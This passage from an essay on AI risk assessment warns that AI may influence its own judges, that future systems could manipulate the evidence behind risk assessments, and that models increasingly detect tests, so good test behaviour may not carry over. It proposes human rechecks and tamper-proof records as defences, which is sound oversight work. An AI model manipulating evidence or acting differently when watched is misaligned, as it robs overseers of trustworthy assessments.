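AI could also influence the judges, a concern that did not arise with CFCs and the ozone measurements. AI already helps to assess AI; for example, Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the report. The company warns in its policy that future systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, so good behaviour in a test may not carry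 over to ordinary use. People who get their news and advice from chatbots may also come to judge AI more kindly, or more harshly, than they otherwise would.

This last problem is manageable if some of the evidence doesn't depend on AI. Researchers can store copies of today's surveys and test results where nobody can change them, have people recheck a random sample of AI-produced assessments, and run trials that end in a physical measurement, such as whether the cells in the Boston laboratory survived.
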